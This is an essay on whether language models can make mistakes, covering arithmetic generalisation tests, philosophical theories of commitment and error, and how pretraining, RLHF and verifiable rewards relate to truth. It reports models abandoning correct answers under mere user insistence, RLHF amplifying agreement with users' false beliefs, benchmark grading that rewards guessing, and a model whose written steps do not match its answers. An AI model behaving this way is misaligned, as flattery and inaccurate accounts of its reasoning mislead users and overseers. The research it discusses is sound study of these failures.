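The recursion test spelled out column addition step by step for five models, which had to record the remaining digits, the carry and the partial answer after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of totals right for 5-digit numbers and 39% for 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. But only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct totals for 5-digit numbers came with a correct record of the steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 at every step, so its record led to 100000, but it then gave the correct total, 96460.

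### No rule, or a rule badly carried out?

A tired person also gets long sums wrong, and we don't conclude that she was never adding. But Barman and colleagues expect someone who knows the rule to get gradually worse as memory and attention give out, rather than to fail suddenly. Lucie-7B had 98.6% accuracy up to 30 digits. By a rough estimate, if it had made independent slips at a constant rate in each column, it should still have got more than 95% right at 34 digits. Its actual score just beyond the trained range was far lower, so an accumulation of such slips can't explain the collapse.

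Qwen3-32B's decline in the recursion test looks more like occasional errors adding up over longer problems. If the errors behind its 90% accuracy at five digits were independent, the same error rate would give about 48% accuracy at 35 digits, not very far above the 39% it achieved. On the same assumption, Llama-3.1-70B would have scored about 25%, but it got none right.

A sudden collapse doesn't prove that there was no rule, though. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly until the answer no longer fits, and we don't conclude that it was computing quus. Something similar may be true of the small models. Marking the columns raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at the longest lengths from 0% to 34.2% without giving it instructions for carrying, which suggests that part of the problem was keeping the digits lined up. Barman, Naim and Asher acknowledge that longer sums test both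 whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can add them.

We can open the calculator and find a circuit that treats each digit in the same way. Evidence that a network used the same routine for every column would similarly support the view that it was adding and had failed to carry out the procedure. Some researchers have found instead that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb. If so, a small model may have no column routine to extend, and its wrong answers on numbers longer than those it was trained on would not be failures to carry one out. Kripke would add that even a circuit can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designers wanted.

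Qwen3-32B's written steps show a different kind of failure. A tired accountant who writes the wrong digit in a column usually gets a wrong total, because she reads the total off the columns. But across all the lengths tested, only 28 of the model's 594 correct totals matched the result of its written steps, so it hardly ever got a correct total by following them. By Kripke's test, the totals are a reason to say that the model means addition, but the steps are a reason to doubt it.

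These experiments also have practical limits. All the models have public weights, most are small, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning for the word problems and the recursion test. A model that could run code might pass the sum to an ordinary program and get it right at any of these lengths. Kripke's argument raises a more fundamental problem, because it limits what we can conclude from failures as well as from successes. If a finite list of right answers fits many rules, so does a finite list that includes wrong ones, whether a model or a person gave the answers.

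The wrong sums are still false, whatever rule the network followed. If models' words get their reference from human use, the plus sign has the meaning people gave it when Llama-3.2-1B completes "a + b =" with the wrong number. The collapse doesn't settle whether the network itself was trying to add, or doing anything that could count as adding, so it also doesn't settle whether the network made a mistake of its own.

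### When every reader accepts a falsehood

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the people in a conversation with a language model apply standards of correctness. He treats the conversation as a language game, Wittgenstein's term for an activity that gives words their use. People enforce the standards and are accountable for what follows, and a model's output has no standing in the conversation until somebody takes it up. An output can therefore be wrong without being the model's mistake. On this view, a hallucination arises when readers expect truth from text that a system produced without any commitment to truth.

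Barman and colleagues see a similar asymmetry. A community keeps correcting a speaker, while a test compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments, even if developers may later retrain the model. But they add that even when a practice settles which answer is correct, we can't infer from it what ability produced the answer.

Suppose a model outputs the claim that a medieval bridge had seven arches when it had six. The bridge is gone, and every reader, including every historian, believes the claim. Fenoglio writes that the human participant "determines" whether an output is accurate. If this means that readers make an output accurate by accepting it, then the bridge had seven arches, which is absurd. If it means that readers find out whether an output is accurate, then they have all failed here and the claim is false. Fenoglio seems to need the second meaning, because he also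 says that readers with less expertise miss some errors, and an error must exist before anyone can miss it. His theory then explains why people are responsible for checking the model's claim, but whether the claim is true depends on how many arches the bridge had.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) reach a related view in *Plausibility as Failure*. Over three rounds, three members of their team judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them. The raters tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that plausible text and readers' shortcuts produce error together, and that error is not solely a property of what the model does.

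For the third round, Oliveira and colleagues wrote questions about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the area. None of the three evaluators objected, but the researchers still call the answer misleading, because a charter that doesn't exist can't have changed. Their verdict therefore can't rest on the evaluators' reactions.

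The case is somewhat unclear, since UNESCO may have done some of the things on Gemini's list. LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, made a plainer error by stating that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025. Whether that sentence misleads anyone depends on the reader as well as the model, and in this sense the two can produce an error together, though with only three evaluators the study can't show how often this happens. But the sentence was false before anyone read it. Even if everyone believed it, including the researchers who invented the charter, UNESCO would still not have adopted one in May 2025. If its members later adopted a charter with the same text, LeChat would still have given the wrong date.

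## Must a system stand by its claims before it can be wrong?

LeChat produced the false statement that UNESCO adopted a charter on AI education in May 2025. If a journalist had reported this, readers could have asked her for a source, and she would have had to find one or withdraw the report. LeChat might have apologised if somebody had complained, but it isn't obvious that it owed anyone a source. Some philosophers think this difference decides whether LeChat can make a mistake, because they think only someone who can commit to a claim, defend it and take it back can be wrong.

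### Keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has worked out this view in detail. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes making a claim as committing oneself to it and so taking responsibility for it. To understand a claim, a listener has to know what else the speaker is committed to by making it, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what it rules out.

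Imagine that Nadia and Tom are choosing paint. Nadia looks at a swatch under a lamp and says that it is red. She is now also committed to its being coloured. Tom asks how she knows, and she answers that she has just looked. He points out that the lamp is red, so a white card would look the same. They take the swatch to the window, where Nadia sees that it is white and says so. She can't keep both claims, so she withdraws the first. Her score changes as follows:

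| What happens | Is Nadia committed to "The swatch is red"? | Is she entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| She looks and makes the claim | Yes | Yes, as far as either of them knows |
| Tom points out the red lamp | Yes | No, unless she finds another reason |
| She calls the swatch white and withdraws her first claim | No | No |

For Brandom, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. He uses this relation to explain when one claim implies another. Everything incompatible with the swatch's being red is also incompatible with its being vermilion, so "The swatch is vermilion" implies "The swatch is red". Brandom thinks such relations give sentences their content.

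A parrot could make the same sounds as Nadia, but Brandom denies that it would have claimed anything, because it doesn't understand what it would be committing itself to. He can accept that a parrot's "We're closed" is false when a customer takes it as English, while still denying that the bird has made a false claim.

### Why agreement doesn't make the swatch red

Brandom allows that commitments and entitlements are social statuses, which exist because people treat each other as having them. This seems to make being right a matter of what a community accepts. Brandom, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, answers by comparing two claims:

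1. The swatch is red.
2. I can now properly claim that the swatch is red.

Whenever Nadia can appropriately make the first claim, she can appropriately make the second. A theory that explained meaning only by when a claim is appropriate would therefore give them the same meaning. But they rule out different things. If rational beings had never evolved, nobody could properly claim anything, though something could still be red. And if there were no swatch, but something stimulated Nadia's optic nerve just as a red swatch would, she might properly claim that the swatch was red and be wrong.

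The same test works for a whole community. "Everyone is entitled to claim that the swatch is red" can be true even if the swatch is white, so it can't mean the same as "The swatch is red". Brandom also rejects the common suggestion that a claim is true if ideally informed people would be entitled to make it. He thinks any account of "ideally informed" will either rely on the idea of truth or be trivial.

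Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, objects that Brandom doesn't clearly separate this question about objectivity from a question about truth. The difference between being true and being well supported also applies to claims that aren't objective in Brandom's sense. For instance, Nadia might have good grounds for thinking that Tom is entitled to some claim when he isn't. So showing that "The swatch is red" isn't about speakers doesn't explain what makes it true.

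That seems right, but Brandom's argument still shows how people whose standards are social can talk about a swatch and not only about each other. It therefore also shows how they can make sense of the idea that they are all wrong about the swatch, and whether they are wrong then depends on its colour.

### McDowell's friction

Reinikainen's *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* describes a long-standing worry that views like Brandom's must show how the world constrains what people say. Without that constraint, a practice would spin without friction in a void, an image from John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994).

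McDowell thought the world must give us reasons for our beliefs, not just cause them. If a tornado carries a man back to a place he was banished from, it excuses his being there but doesn't justify it. Similarly, a knock on the head might cause Nadia to believe that the swatch is white without giving her any reason to believe it. McDowell's solution is that experience can present a thinker with a fact. When Nadia looks at the card by the window, she sees that it is white, and that fact is her reason for believing it.

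Suppose a coding model runs a test, gets a failure and withdraws its claim that a function works. The code has affected what the model writes. McDowell would ask whether the failure gave the model a reason or merely caused a different output. We can't tell from the new output, because we would expect it in either case.

However, Nadia could be wrong even if her belief came from the knock on the head. If the swatch were red, her belief would be mistaken, however badly supported it was. McDowell could reply that she has plenty of other beliefs that do rest on experience, and that a creature with none would have no beliefs to be wrong about. This reply makes reasons a condition for having content at all, which needs a separate defence.

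### Results that cannot be so

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, argued that objectivity depends on a commitment to reject impossible results. Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* discusses Haugeland's book *Having Thought*. Haugeland thought that an account of objectivity fails if it can't make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. People can't all be consistently wrong about what a proper greeting is, since whatever everyone counts as a proper greeting is one.

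Suppose a walker sees an animal across a field and takes it for a deer, but finds a cow when she gets closer. Her two observations conflict only if she holds that a deer can't turn into a cow. She also has to keep to that principle when observations clash, because if she dropped it each time, no observation could ever count against another. Haugeland therefore thought that she must try to find out what went wrong and, if she repeatedly fails, be prepared to give up that whole way of describing things.

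In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to travel slightly faster than light. Most physicists didn't believe the result, and the team eventually traced it to faults in its equipment, including a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Physicists found the error because they wouldn't accept both the measurement and the theory it contradicted.

Jackman objects that Haugeland makes the standards themselves immune to error. If everything we call a cat turned out to have always been a robot, Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats, whereas Jackman thinks we would have been wrong about what cats are. Similarly, if the OPERA result had held up, physicists would presumably have concluded that they were wrong about the speed limit, not that there were no neutrinos. This matters for language models because a model could learn a false principle that everyone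 who wrote its training text accepted.

A model can reject the claim that a bicycle wheel 70 cm across travels 3 metres in one turn. Accounting software also rejects entries that don't balance, more reliably than most people do. Yet we wouldn't normally say that the software is committed to anything, only that the accountants who ordered it are committed to balanced books. So Haugeland must have meant more by commitment than rejecting impossible results.

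In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith tried to say what else is needed. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and "judgment" for deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes one of his requirements in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. For a system to take an object to be an object, there must be a difference between right and wrong for it, and "that difference must matter, to it". Smith thought no existing approach to AI had begun to address how to build judgment.

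People don't always meet this standard. A bored contestant in a pub quiz may not care where Kalai took his doctorate, but she is wrong if she says it was at Harvard. Smith could answer that many other things matter to her, and that people only sometimes reach the ideal of judgment. If so, she can still be wrong about Kalai's doctorate without caring about it.

### Can training hold a model to its word?

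Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's account suits language models well. It explains meaning by the inferences people accept, so it doesn't require a model to have intentions. A model can learn to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" because people use the words that way, without anyone programming a rule of logic.

Brandom's own account includes both inferences between sentences and the circumstances in which people apply a word, such as looking at a swatch before calling it red. He thinks that inferences between sentences alone could be enough only for some abstract mathematical concepts, if for any. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a model trained only on text may fit only a narrower version of the account, limited to those inferences. They don't consider this a serious problem, because models that accept images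 may fit the broader version.

They depart further from Brandom on truth by proposing a consensus theory for chatbots, in which human feedback is the basis of correctness and a low rating during RLHF works as a kind of sanction. In one of their examples, somebody replaces every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and the model learns to give that answer. If the raters also approved of the answer, it would seem to be correct under the consensus theory.

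But Arai and Tsugawa themselves describe this as a case in which people distort truths about the world. That description makes sense only if, regardless of what the raters prefer, apples aren't rainbow-coloured. Brandom's comparison leads to the same conclusion, because "Raters approve of this answer" and "Apples are rainbow-coloured" rule out different things. We can apply his account of inference to models without accepting a consensus theory of truth.

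In *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (2023), Mirco Sambrotta also starts from Brandom but reaches a much more negative view of models. Sambrotta argues that a language user must follow rules of inference, not merely tend to act in line with them, and that this requires taking responsibility for what one says. People teach each other to do so through praise, blame and punishment. Sambrotta thinks we can't yet hold machines responsible in this way, because they can't suffer or enjoy anything and so can't appreciate a punishment or reward as such.

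Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, relies less on suffering and mainly argues that RLHF adjusts a model to statistical regularities without making it answerable for anything. A chatbot can offer reasons and retract a claim when a user complains, but nobody has committed to the claim. Sambrotta calls the outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts".

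The two sides use different ideas of a sanction. If a sanction is any response that makes an output less likely in future, RLHF provides sanctions, but so does recalibrating a thermometer. If the recipient must understand the sanction as a response to a broken commitment, a change to a network's weights doesn't obviously qualify. Sambrotta's later argument is better than the one about suffering, because someone so depressed that praise and blame no longer affected her could still wrongly claim that a train leaves at noon.

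### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, takes its definition of bullshit from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Both are produced without concern for truth, but only hard bullshit involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it has something like intentions. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model misperceived something it was trying to report. They also point out that the same process produces the model's true and false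 statements, so the true ones are bullshit too.

Sarah Fisher takes a more qualified view in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). She accepts that a model can bullshit by answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that a model with suitable guardrails needn't do so. A model that looked up Kalai's dissertation in a library catalogue and withheld its answer when it found nothing would hardly be treating the truth as irrelevant. Someone could still call the model indifferent because only its developers care about the truth, but the word would then describe its lack of feelings rather than how it arrives at its answers.

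The charge is also compatible with calling an output false. A salesman may say that a car has had one owner without knowing or caring whether it has. If it has had three, he has said something false. Even if Hicks and colleagues are right about GPT-4o's attitude, or lack of one, the title it gave for Kalai's dissertation would still be wrong.

### Evidence and pressure

If Nadia stands by a claim, a good reason should move her more than insistence does. Tom's remark about the lamp undermined her entitlement to her claim in a way that repeating "Are you sure?" would not have. Researchers can look for the same difference in models by disputing their answers both with good reasons and with insistence alone.

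In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models a range of classification tasks and then challenged their answers without offering evidence. On average, accuracy fell by 17% and the models changed their answers 46% of the time, so often that Nadia would be a poor witness if she did the same.

In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. Some rebuttals simply contradicted the model, while others added arguments or citations that at least looked like evidence. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, moving to a correct answer in 43.52% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 14.66%.

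Fanous and colleagues call both kinds of change sycophancy, meaning that the model put agreement with the user ahead of its own reasoning. But about three-quarters of the changes were improvements, and someone who drops a wrong answer for a good reason is doing what Brandom expects of a speaker. The type of rebuttal is more informative. Simple contradiction was the most effective way to move models to correct answers, which doesn't look much like a response to evidence. Models were most often moved to incorrect answers by rebuttals with citations, but this is harder to fault, since a person who couldn't look up a citation might reasonably defer to it too.

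In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in reply to the model's answer than when the model had to judge the answer and the counterargument side by side. Models were also more easily persuaded by a rebuttal with a wrong conclusion when it included detailed reasoning. The first result is stronger evidence against the idea that models stand by their claims, because presenting a counterargument as an objection doesn't change the reasons for or against the answer.

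Models can also stick to their first answers too much. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question with two options, gave them advice from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked them to choose again. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were less likely to change their answer when their first answer was shown to them. They also gave advice against that answer more weight than advice in favour of it, in a way that didn't fit the standard rules of probability.

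Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. A better test would also vary evidence and pressure separately for the same answers, both right and wrong. To pass, a model would have to keep a right answer when a user merely insisted it was wrong, and give up a wrong answer when shown a good reason.

Sambrotta would say that even this model only conformed to the rules, because behaviour alone can't show that anyone has undertaken a commitment. But we also judge each other's commitments mostly by behaviour. Sambrotta could add that people have a long history of holding one another to account. But if commitment depends on that history, a model's failure to keep its answers under pressure isn't evidence that it lacks commitments either, since people often break theirs.

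### Error without responsibility

A frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error if its neural state has the function of detecting flies, even though the frog has never defended a claim. Burge would say that someone who looks into an Ames room misperceives the people in it even if she can't give or ask for reasons. If either case is a real error, a system must be able to stand by its claims to be responsible for them, but not to be wrong.

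Ordinary cases also show that being mistaken and being responsible for a false claim can each occur without the other. A three-year-old who thinks the moon is following her car is mistaken, though nobody would hold her to it. A liar who says he was at home all evening can be held to that claim, but he isn't mistaken about where he was.

Brandom can accept the second case easily, but the frog and the child are harder for him. His best reply is that the frog has no content to be wrong about, because it infers nothing from there being a fly. The disagreement is then about what content requires. It seems plausible that a creature needs some grasp of reasons to think that UNESCO adopted a charter, but much less plausible that it needs this to misperceive where a fly is.

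David Papineau argues instead, in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), that the norms of judgment derive from moral or personal values, particularly the value people attach to truth. On this view, a state could be false before anyone cared about it, and the idea that one ought to avoid false states would come from people who did care. Even Smith, who thought that nothing matters to computers, wrote that most of them "represent the world in ways that matter to us, not to them". A system that represents the world can presumably represent it wrongly.

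A chatbot's sentence can be false even if its content doesn't originate with the chatbot. If the words have their ordinary meanings, their content comes from people who hold each other to their claims. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. When Moffatt complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

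Sambrotta doubts that chatbots speak on anyone's behalf, because usually no identifiable person or body takes responsibility for what they produce in ordinary conversations. In Moffatt's case the airline was responsible, at least once the tribunal had ruled. But the chatbot's sentence misstated the airline's policy as soon as it appeared on his screen, before anyone had accepted responsibility for it.

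## Does training correct a model against the facts or against its developers' judgments?

Suppose Air Canada had wanted to train its chatbot to stop misstating the bereavement policy. Its engineers could have trained the model on more pages from the airline's website, asked staff to choose the better of two answers, or written a program to compare each answer with the policy. Each method produces a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. The policy can affect that number only through the web pages, the staff or the program, so a mistake in any of these could train the model to give a false answer.

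### What each kind of training penalises

Pretraining lowers a model's average cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss for that word is −ln p. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

This formula has no term for truth. Suppose that four-fifths of the training sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and the rest with "Sydney". If the model has nothing else to go on, it gets its lowest average loss, 0.50, by giving Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would answer correctly more often, but its loss would be 0.93. In practice the surrounding text helps, since an atlas is less likely than a careless forum post to say "Sydney". But pretraining still rewards the model for predicting "Sydney" when a forum post says it.

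Pretraining also discourages models from answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never states a falsehood. It could look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict ordinary text very badly, so pretraining would never produce it. They therefore think some false statements are inevitable in base models, but not in every language model.

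RLHF penalises an answer when raters prefer another one, and a verifiable reward penalises it when it fails an automatic check. In mathematics, the check usually gives 1 if the final answer matches a stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model that named Sydney as Australia's capital would avoid the first penalty if the raters made the same mistake, and the second if somebody had stored "Sydney" as the answer.

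### When most raters prefer the false answer

To see how strongly raters' mistakes can affect a model, suppose that it gives a true answer to some question half the time and a false one the other half, and that 70% of raters prefer the false answer. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that reproduces the raters' choices. A common formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

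P(a rater prefers false to true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_false − r_true))

Setting the left side to 0.7 gives a difference in scores of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Training then raises the model's average score minus a penalty, which is a weight λ times a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, the odds of the false answer are multiplied by e^(0.85/0.5), which is about 5.4. The model therefore goes from giving the false answer 50% of the time to about 84%.

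With a weight of 1, the model would give the false answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. With a weight of 0.25, it would do so 97% of the time. So a lightly restrained model can give the false answer much more often than raters preferred it. The result also depends on how often the old model gave the false answer. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same training with a weight of 0.5 would raise this to about 5%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the general point that this kind of amplification almost disappears when a model is already confident of its answer.

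The calculation never uses the fact that the answer is false. If 70% of raters had preferred the true answer, the same steps would have trained the model to give the true answer 84% of the time. Real training only approximates this calculation, because developers collect a limited number of comparisons and the networks can't fit them perfectly.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters who know the facts may still prefer a false answer. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for its truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.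 Using separate raters would help with one person's mistake, but less with a mistake that nearly everybody makes.

Shapira and colleagues call a response sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys. They show that, when training is gentle and the reward model fits the raters' choices, sycophancy grows if agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections. An agreeing response can beat most corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose it beats nine of ten possible corrections by 55% to 45%, but loses to the tenth by 95% to 5%. The average difference in score, in log-odds, is about 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so training would favour correction.

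Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

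They then gave a model several attempts at each question and kept the answer with the highest score. Allowing more attempts made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic when the reward favoured agreement, and less likely when it favoured correction. This is good evidence that the reward causes the change. But the 30 to 40% figure isn't an estimate of how often chatbots agree with users' mistakes, because the researchers had both kinds of response written specifically for the study.

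Reynolds predicts that feedback based on people's preferences should improve how well a model converses before it improves how well its outputs match the facts. The experiment gives this some support, though the reward models gave true answers higher scores on most of the questions.

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a user's false belief. In the example with 70% of raters, the smallest penalty that would stop training from making things worse is 0.85, the amount by which the false answer was ahead. That penalty would only keep the model at 50%. The method requires a person or program to identify which of the users' beliefs are false, which can't be determined from the raters' preferences.

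### Why guessing pays

Grading a model against stored answers avoids the raters' preference for agreement, but it can encourage the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues think models guess like this partly because of how people grade them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know", so answering is better however small p is. Of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests of models) they examined, nine graded this way. Only WildBench, in which a language model awards marks from 1 to 10, could give some credit for "I don't know".

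A developer that chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 also encourages guessing during training. The facts still have some influence, because only correct guesses earn points, but a false answer scores no lower than no answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the question. Answering then has an expected score of

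p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. For t = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average under ordinary grading, but loses almost a whole point when t = 0.5.

School examinations have used similar rules. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question. This penalty corresponds to t = 0.2, the chance of guessing correctly at random, so a student gained nothing on average from a blind guess.

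Somebody has to choose the threshold t, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the choice may be somewhat arbitrary. A hospital might reasonably want a much higher threshold than a pub quiz team. This part of the score expresses a judgment by developers or examiners about how much worse a false answer is than no answer, but 3 July is the wrong date for Kalai's birthday whatever threshold they choose.

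### When the check is wrong

A fair scoring rule is of little use if the stored answer is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and its solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The benchmark is called "Verified" because people checked the problems before its release.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and would reject many working solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the description never mentioned.

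OpenAI had picked problems that were difficult for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which alone make up 16% of all 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were also broken.

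Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too, even though an answer is either right or wrong and nobody has to judge how well it is written. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced an update to address errors in 42% of the problems. According to its list of changes, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. An AI-assisted review had flagged many of the errors, and Epoch waited for people to review them before releasing new scores.

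An earlier correction is a clearer example of a check rejecting a true answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its own grading of one problem. GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had already answered the problem correctly, so Epoch raised their scores.

Conversely, some benchmarks use a language model to compare an answer with the stored one, and Kalai and colleagues note that this model may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer. The table below shows the possibilities when a model answers a question about the capital of Australia and earns a reward if its output matches the label, meaning the stored answer.

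| Output | Label | Fact | Reward | Is the output false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | 1 | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | 0 | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | 0 | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | Canberra | 1 | Yes |
| I don't know | Canberra | Canberra | 0 | No |

A verifiable reward is computed from the output and a label rather than from the fact that makes the output true or false, so it corrects a model against the facts only as far as the labels are right. Shapira and colleagues describe a biased check as a specification failure, because a properly specified check would distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A reward model that accurately reproduces raters' mistakes is a different problem, but either can train a model to say "Sydney".

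People can compare a label with the fact and correct the label, as Epoch did. This would make no sense if the label determined what was correct. But a corrected label affects a model only if somebody uses it to train or check the model again.

### Better answers from random rewards

Rewards that contain no information about the right answers can still make a model more accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

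Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training algorithm, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of each token. They argue that because of this limit, random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tended to do instead of cancelling out on average. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running it, and random or other uninformative rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. According to the lay summary of *Spurious Rewards*, these models do better at mathematics when they reason this way. Models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from such rewards.

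A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

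Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They also found that some of the apparent gains on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the format of the questions. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall answers from pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) defends a similar view.

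Memorised answers may not explain every case, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that misleading or uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though it almost never reasoned in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an early version of OLMo-2 whose accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with random rewards. The model was told to solve a mathematics problem but given random tokens instead of one, so it couldn't have been practising memorised solutions to the training problems. Removing the instruction sharply changed the result, so the instruction seems to have prompted useful habits that some of the random updates then strengthened.

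*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and limits on updates. Whatever the cause, a coin toss can't have shown the model which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from abilities or memories the model already had.

So a rise in accuracy during training doesn't by itself show that the check corrected the model. Researchers also need to compare the rise with what random rewards would have produced, as Shao and colleagues recommend. The improvement on Wu and colleagues' fresh arithmetic problems passes this test, because correct rewards helped and random ones didn't.

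The difference also matters for what a model's internal states represent. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a state can acquire the function of tracking the world if training favours it because it helps produce accurate answers. Random rewards can't favour a state for that reason. So two models could become equally accurate even though training selected only one of them for accuracy.

### If the developers had approved

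Training usually rewards what developers or their raters approve of, so we need a way to tell whether an output is wrong for a reason other than their disapproval. One test is to ask whether it would still be wrong if the developers had approved of it, knowing exactly what it contained.

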